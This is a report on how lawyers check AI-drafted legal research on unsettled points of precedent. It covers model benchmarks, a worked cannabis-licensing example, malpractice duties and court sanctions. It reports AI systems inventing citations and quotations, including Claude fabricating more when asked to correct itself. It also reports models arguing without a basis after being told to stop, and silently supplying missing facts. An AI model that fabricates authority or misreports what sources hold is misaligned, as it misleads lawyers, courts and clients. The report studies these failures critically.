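Gemini therefore missed nine of the 30 cases that were no longer law and 22 of the 49 that a later court had criticized. The lawyer would have received no warning about nearly half of the criticized cases, a group that includes decisions like *Bivens*. Some of the supposed errors were reasonable, however, because the labels overlap and lawyers disagree about whether a court has criticized a case or merely declined to follow it.

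Gemini found 12 of the 16 conflicts in the reference labels, but it also reported about 22 others. Sixteen examples are too few to establish a reliable rate. In all 16, the later court had noted the disagreement itself, so Gemini only had to recognize a judge's statement that authorities conflict. That is much easier than finding two decisions from different courts and working out that they cannot both be right.

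Demir and Canbaz also scored errors by severity, from 5 for a case that is no longer law down to 1 for a neutral mention. They gave a noted conflict a 2, lower than a case that a court had distinguished. That ranking makes sense for checking whether a single case is still valid, but the conflict was the most important fact about the law for the worker whose claim in 2018 depended on whether she sued in New York or Atlanta.

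### Points that no court has decided

When no court has decided a point, a lawyer can still argue from similar cases, but she has to know that she is doing so. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested whether models could recognize when even that kind of argument was unavailable. They invented trade secret disputes and described each as a list of facts, such as whether an employee had agreed not to disclose information. The models had to argue for the plaintiff from one earlier case, answer for the defendant from another, and then reply for the plaintiff.

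The eight models scored over 90 percent on avoiding invented facts when the cases had something in common. The researchers then supplied earlier cases that shared no relevant facts with the dispute and told the models to stop if they found no basis for an argument. Most of the models still produced one. In a memo, such an argument could give a client false confidence in a claim that no precedent supports.

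Training can improve this behavior. For each of 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, prepared some search results that included the passage with the answer and some that did not. They then trained reward models, which score possible answers and can guide the training of other systems, to score a refusal higher than an unsupported answer when the passage was missing.

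The best combination of training data raised the reward model's share of correct preferences by up to 25.6 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 16.2 points on a test about American housing law, although most of the legal training material was Victorian. The reward model can rank a refusal above a bad answer, but it does not write legal advice, and another AI model had judged which answers were better.

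A more basic limit is that the answer in this experiment existed, and the researchers had removed it from the search results. Demir did much the same with his holdings. A system that passes either test can report that the answer is not in the material it has. To tell the London partner that no court has decided the airline question, it would also have to search the right courts thoroughly and recognize that the cases it found decide something else.

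A system may also miss an open question because the user left out the fact that makes it open. If the junior lawyer forgot to mention the airline's bankruptcy, the two-year limit would look simple and the system would have nothing to flag. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in missing details 41 percent of the time, when they should have asked for them or declined to answer.

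These experiments cover the five kinds of open question unevenly:

| Kind of open question | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds no authority | Removed holdings and passages; genuine cases missing from a free database | Whether the system can tell a gap in the database from a gap in the law |
| No court has decided the point | Trade secret disputes with no comparable case | Real undecided questions |
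| A later court overruled the authority | 236 Supreme Court overrulings | Finding the later decision; knowing which parts of the old law survive |
| Later courts weakened it | 49 criticized or questioned cases | Judging how much force the case has left |
| Courts disagree | 16 conflicts that a court had noted | Finding a conflict that no court has pointed out |

None of them gave a model a real point that no court had decided, or asked it to notice a conflict between decisions from two courts.

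Researchers could build a more direct test from questions that courts later settled. They could limit a system to decisions published before 2018 and ask whether the ban on sex discrimination at work covered sexual orientation. A good answer would describe the courts' disagreement and cite the decisions on each side. Researchers would need to pair each open question with a settled one, so that a system could not score well by calling every question open.

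However, current models have probably learned how the Supreme Court ruled in 2020. When Demir showed Gemini only a case's citation and five possible holdings, it picked the correct holding 74 percent of the time, so hiding the later decisions would not remove them from the model's memory. Questions that are still open today would avoid this problem, but experienced lawyers would first have to agree on which questions those are.

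## How a lawyer reviews an open question of precedent

Lawyers often have to file on questions that the courts have left open. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* lists 97 disagreements among the federal appeals courts that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still unresolved when the report came out. The Supreme Court takes up few of them. *High Court Won't Settle Circuit Split Over Automatic Stays* (Mehta, 2026) reported one such refusal on 19 October 2026.

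A disagreement over cannabis licenses is simple enough to follow through a whole review. The US Constitution generally bars a state from favoring its own residents over out-of-state competitors, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Several states license cannabis businesses even though cannabis is illegal under federal law, and the open question is whether the principle still applies to those licenses.

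Mondaq's *Can States Favor Local Cannabis Businesses?* (2026) describes a conflict among federal appeals courts over whether the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to favor local businesses, applies to cannabis. The First Circuit, which includes Maine and Massachusetts, held in 2022 that it does, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2025. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which includes the West Coast, held that it does not. On 23 February the Supreme Court declined to hear a Maryland case that raised the issue. That refusal did not decide which side is right, so the conflict remained.

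Suppose that Maryland limited cannabis licenses to people who had lived there for two years. The rule is hypothetical, but the court decisions in this example are real. A California investor asks the firm in the airline example to challenge the rule in the federal court in Baltimore. The junior lawyer in Chicago has a draft argument from the AI system, and someone has noticed that the legal question is open.

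### The question, the court and the date

The reviewer first restates the question narrowly enough that a case could resolve it. For example, "Can a state favor local cannabis businesses?" combines two questions: whether the state's rule discriminates against outsiders and, if so, whether the dormant Commerce Clause applies to cannabis.

The Fourth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Baltimore court, has answered only the question about discrimination. In *Jensen v. Maryland Cannabis Administration*, a Californian challenged a program that favored several groups of applicants, including people who had spent two years at a Maryland college with many low-income students. The court upheld the program because people from other states could qualify by attending one of those colleges. A two-year residency rule would discriminate openly, so the investor's case would raise the question the court avoided.

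The answer also depends on where she sues. She would have to challenge a local rule in each place, but the trial judge would start from different law:

| Court | Binding appeal decision | Does the principle apply to cannabis? |
|---|---|---|
| Portland, Maine | *Northeast Patients* (First Circuit, 2022) | Yes |
| New York | *Variscite NY Four* (Second Circuit, 2025) | Yes |
| Seattle | *Peridot Tree* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | No |
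| Baltimore | None on this point | Open |

The date of the search matters just as much. A search in December 2025 would have found two appeals courts supporting the investor's position and none opposing it. The reviewer therefore records the date of her search and repeats the search on the day of filing. She looks for a new Fourth Circuit decision, a rehearing in the Ninth Circuit or a Supreme Court decision to take up the issue. She also checks that cannabis is still illegal under federal law, because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends on it.

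### Reading the leading decisions

The reviewer then reads all four appeal decisions in full, including any dissents. For each, she notes the rule the court considered, the point it decided, its reasons, and whether it gave a final judgment or only a preliminary ruling.

Summaries by other lawyers are a poor substitute for reading the cases, even when recent. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle whether people harmed by radiation can rely on state negligence law when they sue nuclear companies. The Eighth Circuit had held that they can. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counts three appeals courts on the other side, while Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five. The writers may have differed on what counts as a decision on the point. A lawyer who wants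 to cite a number in a brief has to read the cases and count them herself.

A lawyer also reads the cases to confirm that the question is open. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited cases for principles they did not contain. In the defender's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense might report that the state's courts are split and cite a case that does not say what the tool claims. A false report of a split could lead a lawyer to concede doubt about a point that is settled in the client's favor.

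*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that a reviewer may also miss errors if she accepts the model's explanation of why a case is relevant.

### What citators show and what they miss

The reviewer runs each case through a citator, which labels every later decision that discusses the case, for example as following, distinguishing or overruling it. The citator also puts a signal on the case itself. Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law* explains the signals in KeyCite, the citator on Westlaw. A red flag means at least one point in the case is no longer good law. A yellow flag means a later court has treated the case negatively without reversing or overruling it.

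Vanderbilt University's research guide tells lawyers to read the later cases carefully because a flag may concern a point that the brief does not use.

Paul Hellyer's 2018 study, the source of Demir and Canbaz's test cases, shows how much three citators disagreed. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, he started with 73 published Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984 and collected 357 later citations of them that at least one citator had labeled negative. All three citators had labeled only 53 of those citations negative.

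Hellyer then read the opinions to see which labels were right. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports overall failure rates of 33 percent for Shepard's, the LexisNexis citator, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for Bloomberg Law's BCite. These rates count both the negative treatments a service missed and those it described wrongly. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) reports that wrong descriptions were a greater problem than missed treatments. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each service mislabeled at least one of them, and one service mislabeled three.

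These figures are eight years old and should not be read as current error rates. They probably understate how much the services missed even in 2018, because the sample could not include a negative treatment that all three overlooked. Some labels are also debatable, and Demir and Canbaz left out 28 of the 357 citations for that reason.

Hellyer's error rates allow a rough estimate of how much a second citator helps. If Shepard's and KeyCite erred independently, both would fail on about 0.33 × 0.38, or 13 percent, of the negative treatments. The true figure was probably higher, because an opinion that confuses one editor is likely to confuse another. It could have been as high as 33 percent if KeyCite had failed wherever Shepard's did.

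The newer comparisons come from companies that sell citators. In September 2026 John Rizner of Filevine, a legal software company, searched Westlaw and Lexis for published opinions that treated *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* negatively. Westlaw listed 28 opinions and Lexis listed 13. Rizner put the overlap at about 41 percent. If he meant the share of all the opinions found, the two lists had 12 in common, so a lawyer using only Lexis would have missed 16 opinions and a lawyer using only Westlaw would have missed one. The comparison covered only one case, and Rizner did not report whether each label was right.

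LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) compared the two services' signals on 1,000 cases about the admissibility of evidence. Shepard's marked 26 of the cases as no longer good law, and KeyCite marked 24. LexisNexis did not report whether these were mostly the same cases, so the services may disagree more than the similar totals suggest. It also did not check whether the signals were correct.

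KeyCite left 77.3 percent of those cases without any flag, so it matters what a missing flag means. In the University of Cincinnati library guide *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols*, Dixon-Caldwell (2025) writes that a case without a flag "is still good law". Thomson Reuters is more cautious. It explains that if case A relies on an older case B, and a later court overrules B without mentioning A, then A shows no direct negative treatment even though the point it depends on has been overruled.

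Some Westlaw plans now display an "Overruling Risk" icon for this situation. Gallagher Law Library's *Overruling Risk* (2018) gives the example of *Weiss v. Lonnquist*, a 2013 Washington decision against a lawyer who claimed that her firm had wrongfully fired her. The icon appeared on *Weiss* because a later court had overruled a case on which it relied. A remote reviewer should check that her own subscription includes the feature before she relies on the absence of an icon.

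### Searching for contrary authority

A citator finds conflicts by following citations, so it can miss a conflict between two decisions if neither cites the other. Filevine's new citator is meant to find such pairs. The lawyer highlights a passage, and the software looks for opinions with similar reasoning as well as those linked by citations. A language model then describes any conflict.

Legal Tech Monitor reports no accuracy figures for this citator. Filevine tested a companion tool on 68 court matters involving suspected AI errors, but that tool checks briefs for false citations. Rizner also acknowledged that a lawyer who highlights one holding might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another holding.

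The reviewer should therefore search as if she were Maryland's lawyer. She looks for decisions that uphold residency rules, decisions that refuse constitutional protection to illegal markets, and trial-court rulings from Maryland, which may persuade the Baltimore judge. She can also check for cases her search terms missed in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026), a regular bulletin on new disagreements among the appeals courts. Once Maryland files its brief, she reads the authorities it cites too.

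A second, independent search can help estimate roughly how many relevant cases are still missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the junior lawyer finds nine relevant cases and a colleague finds eight, six of which are the same. The junior lawyer found six of the colleague's eight cases, or 75 percent. If she also found 75 percent of all the relevant cases, there are about 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12. Together they have found 11, so about one is still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to turn up the same well-known cases, as searches usually do.

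### Deciding which reading is stronger

No decision binds the Baltimore judge on the cannabis question, so the reviewer has to compare the courts' reasons. Two appeals courts favor the investor and a third opposes her, but the judge is free to follow the third.

The investor's best argument is that Congress banned cannabis without giving states permission to favor their own residents. Courts ordinarily require Congress to be very clear before they allow a state to discriminate against outsiders. Maryland would answer that the rule against such discrimination protects trade between states, and that Congress has tried to eliminate this trade. A judge who ruled for the investor would be using a constitutional rule to open a market that federal law forbids.

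A reviewer could reasonably prefer the investor's argument and still expect her to lose fairly often. She should also look for an argument that does not depend on the open point, such as a claim that the licensing agency broke Maryland's own rules.

The lawyer records her conclusion, the strongest reason against it and anything that would change her mind. In this case, she might write that she prefers the First and Second Circuits' view, that the Fourth Circuit has not decided, and that a change in federal cannabis law would weaken the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. A partner in London can then see how she reached her view, which he could not do if she had written only "unsettled".

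### The duty to research unsettled law

The record also matters if the client later sues. In 1967 Rosemary Smith hired Jerome Lewis for her divorce from a general in the California National Guard. Lewis assumed that the pensions belonged to the general alone and left them out of the claim, although they were the couple's only significant asset. When Smith sued him for malpractice, Lewis argued that the law had been too unclear at the time for anyone to blame him.

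In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court rejected that defense and upheld a $100,000 verdict. Every available authority treated the state pension as shared property. Reasonable lawyers could differ about the federal pension, but Lewis had done no reasonable research on that either. The court held that a lawyer need not predict how judges will resolve a debatable point, but must do enough research to make "an informed and intelligent judgment" for the client.

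*Smith* shows why a reviewer should check which part of a case a citator's warning concerns. The same court overruled part of *Smith* in *In re Marriage of Brown* (1976), on a point about pensions, but the duty to research survived. The court applied that duty again in *Aloy v. Mash* (1985), another pension case. A dissenting judge objected that the majority's approach could make a lawyer liable for poorly researched advice that later turned out to be right.

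Relying on an AI memo that describes a point as settled gives a lawyer no defense under *Smith*, because the memo is no substitute for her own informed judgment. She would be in a much stronger position if she had read the conflicting cases, even if she then chose the side that later lost.

### Telling the client

California courts have been less strict about requiring lawyers to tell clients that the law is unsettled. In the California Court of Appeal's *Davis v. Damrell* (1981), another divorced client complained that her lawyer had never told her the law on military pensions was unsettled. According to Lexplug's summary, *Davis v. Damrell*, the court ruled that a lawyer who has done reasonable research and reached an informed judgment has no additional duty to explain that the law is unsettled.

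English law can require more. In 1998 Iain Barker, who was about to sell his company, paid for a scheme meant to let his family inherit the proceeds free of tax. The scheme depended on one reading of a tax statute. More than a decade later the tax authority argued for another, and Barker settled for about £11.3 million. He sued his solicitors for failing to warn him of that risk, although he did not claim that their reading had been negligent.

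The trial judge thought the solicitors' reading was probably right and saw no need for a specific warning. He also gave weight to the fact that several experienced advisers had not noticed the problem. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Barker v Baxendale* (2017). It thought the tax authority was probably right, and that the solicitors should have told Barker there was a significant risk that their advice was wrong.

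Lady Justice Asplin explained that a solicitor can be right about the law and still be negligent for failing to warn of the risk. A warning is very likely to be unnecessary if the provision is clear, but more likely to be necessary if somebody has already disputed the point or litigation has begun. The opposing arguments need not be evenly matched, as the question is "not one of percentages". The court also considered the amount of money at stake, the aggressive nature of the scheme and the likelihood of a challenge.

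The trial judge had found that a specific warning about the disputed reading would have stopped Barker, but a general caution that the authorities might challenge the scheme and win would not. A line in the investor's advice saying that "the law in this area is developing" would be as easy to ignore as the general caution.

A useful letter would tell her that the Fourth Circuit has not decided whether the dormant Commerce Clause applies to cannabis, that the Ninth Circuit has held that it does not, and that this claim fails if the Baltimore court agrees with the Ninth Circuit. It would also advise her against signing a lease on the assumption that she will get a license. This is more than *Davis* seems to require, but the letter takes ten minutes to write, and American ethics rules separately require lawyers to explain matters well enough for clients to make informed decisions.

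### Wording the filing

An AI system might produce this passage for the investor's brief:

> The First Circuit in *Northeast Patients* (2022) and the Second Circuit in *Variscite NY Four* (2025) held that the dormant Commerce Clause applies to state cannabis licensing. Maryland's residency requirement is therefore unconstitutional.

Both cases exist and support the first sentence, so a citation check would find nothing wrong. But a reader would not learn that another appeals court disagrees, and "therefore" implies that the two decisions settle the matter in Maryland. After the review, the passage might read:

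> The Fourth Circuit has not decided whether the dormant Commerce Clause applies to state cannabis licensing. In *Jensen*, it upheld a Maryland program that did not discriminate against nonresidents. Other circuits disagree. The First and Second have applied the Clause to cannabis. *Northeast Patients* (1st Cir. 2022); *Variscite NY Four* (2d Cir. 2025). The Ninth has held that the Clause does not apply to residency requirements for cannabis licenses, because federal law prohibits the drug. *Peridot Tree* (9th Cir. 2026). This Court should follow the First and Second Circuits, because Congress's ban on cannabis did not authorize Maryland to favor its own residents.

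ABA Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) does not require the investor's lawyer to cite *Peridot Tree*, a Ninth Circuit decision, to a court in Baltimore. Under the rule, a lawyer must not knowingly fail to disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to her client, if the other side has not disclosed it. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind a court in Baltimore. They do bind a federal court in Seattle, so she would have to disclose the case there. She would still be wise to cite it in Baltimore, because Maryland's lawyers will almost certainly rely on it and she can answer it first.

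The word "knowingly" protects a lawyer who never looked, as it does in California's current rule on misstating the law, though she may have breached her duty of competence and, in California, the duty in *Smith*. The English conduct code is broader in another respect, because it requires solicitors to draw the court's attention to relevant cases they know of that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome, whether or not those cases bind the court.

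A lawyer who discloses a binding decision can still contest it. In Seattle, the investor's lawyer could cite *Peridot Tree*, accept that it binds the trial judge, and argue that it is wrong so that she can raise the point on appeal. Rule 11 allows this, and the official notes to the rule say that judges should be more tolerant of an argument for changing the law when the lawyer identifies it as one.

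A judge must follow her own circuit's precedent even when other circuits disagree with it. Law360's *Justices Agree To Hear Habeas Case About Circuit Splits* (2026) describes Corey Berry, a Florida prisoner who could not appeal because Eleventh Circuit precedent was against him, although he says other circuits disagree with that precedent. The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to decide whether prisoners in his position should be allowed to appeal.

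### Which steps need a local lawyer

A lawyer in Chicago or London can restate the question, read the decisions, run the citators, search for contrary cases and record the doubt as well as someone in Baltimore if she has the same databases. She also needs to know what each service's signals mean. On KeyCite, a yellow flag covers many kinds of negative treatment, including criticism. For British and Irish cases, vLex's *How to Analyze Case Authority and Precedent* uses yellow for a case that a later court distinguished, and distinguishing a case may leave its authority intact.

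Judging how much authority a decision keeps after it has been overruled or reversed is riskier from a distance, because local rules differ. Marquette University Law School describes a Wisconsin rule that a court of appeals decision loses all its value as precedent once the state supreme court overrules it. According to Dickinson Wright's *Decisions That Have Been Reversed or Vacated "On Other Grounds"*, Michigan courts have disagreed about whether a decision keeps its authority on one point after a higher court has reversed it on another. A London partner could find either state's law in a database, but only if he suspected that the question existed.

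The federal appeals courts also differ on when their judges may depart from earlier decisions. An appeal normally goes to a panel of a few judges, who must follow the circuit's earlier decisions until the full court or the Supreme Court overturns them. But *Conflicts of Precedent*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, explains that in some circuits a panel may abandon an earlier decision if a later Supreme Court ruling has cast doubt on it without overruling it. The same question may therefore be open to a panel in one circuit but not in another.

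For the investor's case, a lawyer admitted in the Baltimore court should confirm which decisions bind the judge, check for local rulings that the others may have missed, and approve the final wording. She should also review the advice to the client about the chances of winning. The firm's other offices can prepare the material for her, including the four opinions and the citator reports, but she should see the list of doubts before the polished draft, while she can still change the argument.

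## Do human reviewers catch the errors, and does distance matter?

The Baltimore lawyer can correct the cannabis brief only if she notices its errors. She may miss errors that any reviewer would miss, or she may miss more because she works far from the people who prepared the draft. These two problems have different remedies. Putting everyone in one office will not help if reviewers miss errors because they do not open the cases.

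### Experiments with law students

In April 2026 four law professors at the University of Minnesota published a randomized trial with one stage that resembles a supervisor's task. About 100 second- and third-year students played associates at a law firm and worked on an obscure subject, servitudes that burden personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant whom the professors thank in their paper, sets out the four tasks:

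1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo that stated a legal rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to new facts in a second memo, again without AI.
4. Everyone revised the second memo with Gemini in 20 minutes.

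Students who used AI on the first task did 50 to 70 percent better on it and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's summary, *Research Insights*. They also wrote better second memos, so using AI early had not weakened their reasoning. In the last task, students with weaker drafts often improved them, but some students with stronger drafts made theirs worse.

That last task most resembles supervision, because a person who already understands the problem receives fluent text from a program and has to decide which changes to keep. Some of the better students apparently kept changes they should have rejected. The professors advise lawyers not to use AI under tight deadlines or when tired.

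But chance could explain part of this pattern. A student whose draft scored unusually well, partly through luck, would tend to score lower the next time even if she had revised it without Gemini. Everyone used Gemini for the revision, so there was no comparison group that spent the 20 minutes editing without it.

Grades, which Choi and colleagues also used in their earlier trial of GPT-4, measure a memo's overall quality but don't show how many of the software's errors each student caught. The trial by Schwarcz and colleagues gives slightly better evidence, because any hallucinations in the work that students with o1-preview handed in were ones they had missed. But nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many others the students removed.

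*From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different things: hallucinations in general models, errors in commercial tools, preferences between human and AI answers, and how well software checks citations. None of them tests lawyers reviewing AI work. In the preference study, law professors judged which answers to contract law questions would be better for students, and they generally preferred the AI's answers to those of other professors. The study did not check the answers against a known standard of correctness.

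### Why reviewers trust software too much

Research outside law suggests that people can keep relying on a program after they have seen it fail. Stetson University (2026) describes an experiment in which players of a business simulation game clearly noticed a support system's errors but hardly changed their behavior. Researchers call this automation complacency.

A good research tool may create a harder problem, because its errors are too rare to keep a reviewer alert. Suppose that 2 percent of its citations are wrong and that the London partner reads three cases from each memo. He would come across a bad citation about once every 17 memos, and the 49 or so good ones in between would each give him reason to think the checking was unnecessary.

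Warnings about AI errors help only somewhat. Scientific American reports an experiment in which Boston University researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex math. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about math had no significant effect. One general warning about AI may therefore not improve every kind of check. Lawyers who learn to look up suspicious case names may still accept a well-written but inaccurate summary of a real case. Some of the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

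People may learn to check citations more from encountering fabricated ones than from being warned about them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Self-reported checking averaged 4.2 out of 5 among students who had come across fabricated citations several times and 2.8 among those who never had. About 82 percent knew that citing an invented case to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71 percent had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

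The survey relied on students' self-reports at a single time, and the cause could run the other way, since a student who checks every citation will find more fabricated ones than a student who checks none. A law school could separate the two explanations by showing a convincing fake citation to a randomly chosen group of students and then measuring how carefully they and the other students checked their next assignment.

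Clients are unlikely to catch errors that a lawyer misses. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) found that lay people could distinguish a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's better than chance, but were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's.

### A correction that nobody checked

Court records show how particular reviews failed. In the Louisiana case *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a law clerk found invented quotations in the first version. W. Paul Wilkins, the lawyer for an injured customer, then asked Claude to fix its own errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces much of the order that sanctioned him for filing the new version without reading it.

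The clerk had checked the first draft, but asking the program for corrections produced new text, which could contain new errors and needed the same check. Judge Jerry Edwards discovered the problem while considering a motion about which evidence the jury could hear. He still granted part of that motion in April 2026, in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (Edwards, 2026). In May he fined Wilkins $1,000 and, as The Straits Times reported, sent him on a three-hour course. He found the lapse "difficult to fathom" because Wilkins had just seen the software invent quotations. The players in the business game behaved similarly.

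Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would make a final check of every citation and quotation before filing. Meanwhile, Lowe's reviewed more of the firm's work and alleged a wider habit of misquoting and misstating the law, according to *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (Mealey's, 2026). The allegation came from an opponent, but it illustrates how one discovered error can lead people to look for others.

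### Three rounds of software and no reader

Steven Feldman relied on software for the checking as well. He defended Affable Avenue in a trademark suit brought by the toy maker Flycatcher in federal court in Manhattan. In June 2025 he filed a brief that cited 60 cases, of which, by his own count, 14 did not exist.

Feldman said he had lost access to one research service and had no time to visit a bar association library. Failla recounted in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used Paxton AI to check citations, and finally put the brief through AI again. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself.

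Feldman suggested that the checking software had introduced the false citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not believe him and concluded that he had generated them with AI and failed to verify them. But even by his own account, repeated automated checks worked poorly. If each of three rounds had independently removed half of the invented cases and left 14, the first draft would have contained about 112, nearly twice the total number of cases in the finished brief. The rounds probably caught far less than half, or they all missed the same cases. Feldman had told another lawyer that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations, so some of the rounds may not have tested whether the cases existed.

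For a later brief, he put the citations in a spreadsheet and said he had downloaded every case, but he checked only the citations and not the substance of the cases. The brief still cited a fictitious appeal decision called *Himmelstein* and a fictitious lower-court decision in the same case. He needed a real New York case with a similar name, which he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

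Failla called reading the underlying case an "indispensable element of legal research". In February 2026 she struck out Affable's papers and entered judgment against the company without a trial, mainly because its lawyer, Feldman, had kept filing false citations after her warnings.

### When each reviewer relies on another

Adding reviewers does not help if each assumes that someone else has read the cases. In *Lafontant v. Coolidge* (2025), a law clerk drafted a memorandum and the lawyer in charge, Mr. Obioha, assigned the review to another lawyer. Obioha then signed the memorandum without checking the accuracy of the cases. In *Smith v. Farwell* (Massachusetts, 2024), a lawyer blamed false citations on an associate and two recent graduates who had not yet passed the bar exam. The judge accepted his apology but fined him $2,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger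 lawyers use fake AI citations*.

Such chains look safer than they are because each person can rely on the others to read the cases. Suppose that each of three people catches 70 percent of the errors that reach them. If they work independently, 2.7 percent of the errors survive (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If only the first person reads the cases and the other two rely on her, 30 percent survive, about 11 times as many. If all three leave the reading to someone else, every error that can be caught only by reading the cases survives.

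### Opposing lawyers as a last check

Opposing lawyers do not always look for errors, even though they have a strong incentive to find them. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a Polish citizen appealed after the immigration authorities refused her a waiver she needed for a visa. Her opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and an imaginary quotation. The government's lawyers did not point them out. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, said their failure "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" than her own lawyer's.

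The false citations appeared in the section on the standard of review, the rule for how closely an appeals court examines the decision being appealed. Nobody disputed that rule, so the government had little reason to study the cases. An opponent will probably read more carefully on a contested open question, but by then the firm has already built its argument on the false citation.

Dec's lawyer denied using AI. She thought she had copied the passage from another brief several months earlier, when her firm's caseload was growing rapidly. FindLaw's *Dec v. Mullin* records that the judges found her denial plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported an undisputed point. They admonished her but imposed no other penalty. A firm that checks citations only when someone admits to using AI would miss a passage like this, which may have passed through several briefs and may not have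 come from AI at all.

In a California case, one side's lawyer cited invented cases in a letter to the other side's lawyer. The judge later asked the lawyer who had received the letter to draft an order. The draft relied on the invented cases, and the judge approved it. None of the three had checked them. When the client of the lawyer who drafted the order appealed, the court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fictitious authority, but held that the client had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, doubt that the federal rules would allow sanctions against a lawyer merely for missing an opponent's false citations, but they recommend checking an opponent's citations anyway.

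In other cases, other parties' lawyers caught the errors. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) contrasts *Dec* with a New York bankruptcy case, *Prince Global*, in which opposing lawyers spotted invented cases in an emergency motion and told the lawyers who had filed it, who then told the court. In *Flycatcher*, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman two days after the first brief. He had found at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

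This kind of checking is expensive. In October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the false citations, after cutting the fees by 10 percent, mainly because Feldman had limited means (National Law Review, 2026). At $575 an hour, the sum claimed implies about 73 hours of work, including investigating the misconduct and preparing the fee claim. Feldman argued that the work was unnecessary, but Failla rejected this because courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' false citations.

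### Why sanctioned cases cannot give an error rate

These cases show ways review can fail, but not how often it fails. Court records leave out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody noticed.

Suppose that N drafts contain a false authority, that the lawyers' own reviews stop a share c of them, and that judges or opponents expose a share d of those that remain. The number of public cases is then

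N × (1 − c) × d.

Very different values can produce the same count, as these invented figures show:

| | Careful profession | Careless profession |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a false authority (N) | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that lawyers stop before filing (c) | 90% | 20% |
| Bad filings that reach a court | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that somebody exposes (d) | 20% | 50% |
| Public cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |

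Charlotin's total of more than 2,300 is therefore compatible with both good and poor reviewing. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The quarterly counts could fall because better software produces fewer bad drafts, because lawyers check more carefully, or because judges and opponents expose fewer errors. Awards like the one in *Flycatcher* could push the count up by giving opponents a reason to look for errors, even if lawyers' own reviews improved. Measuring c requires knowing which errors were in the drafts before review.

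### What changes when the reviewer is somewhere else

Distance should make little difference to a supervisor's reading of the cases now that the opinions are online. Lucian Pera, an ethics lawyer in Memphis, told the ABA Journal that early in his career he worked for a lawyer who pulled every case from the library shelves to check associates' work. Pera does not read every case himself, but he accepts that "it's my responsibility if I don't".

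Distance matters more when a supervisor has to learn something by asking. Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, said that a lawyer generally cannot tell from a brief whether someone used AI to write it. The supervisor has to ask the drafter. Pera asked how anyone can do that "when you can't walk down the hall". Levin shared Fucile's concern that distance makes casual conversations harder. Nicole Hyland, an ethics lawyer at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggested that supervisors start such conversations themselves, for example by asking a junior how she is getting on with an upcoming hearing.

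These are the opinions of three experienced people, and none gave figures. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais measured something similar among software engineers in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023). They studied a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some engineers worked in the same building as all their teammates, and others had teammates in the other building.

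While the offices were open, engineers who sat near their whole team received 22 percent more online feedback on their code. Most of that gap disappeared when everyone worked from home during the pandemic. This suggests that sitting together caused much of the gap, since it should have persisted if the teams in one building had simply contained people who liked giving feedback.

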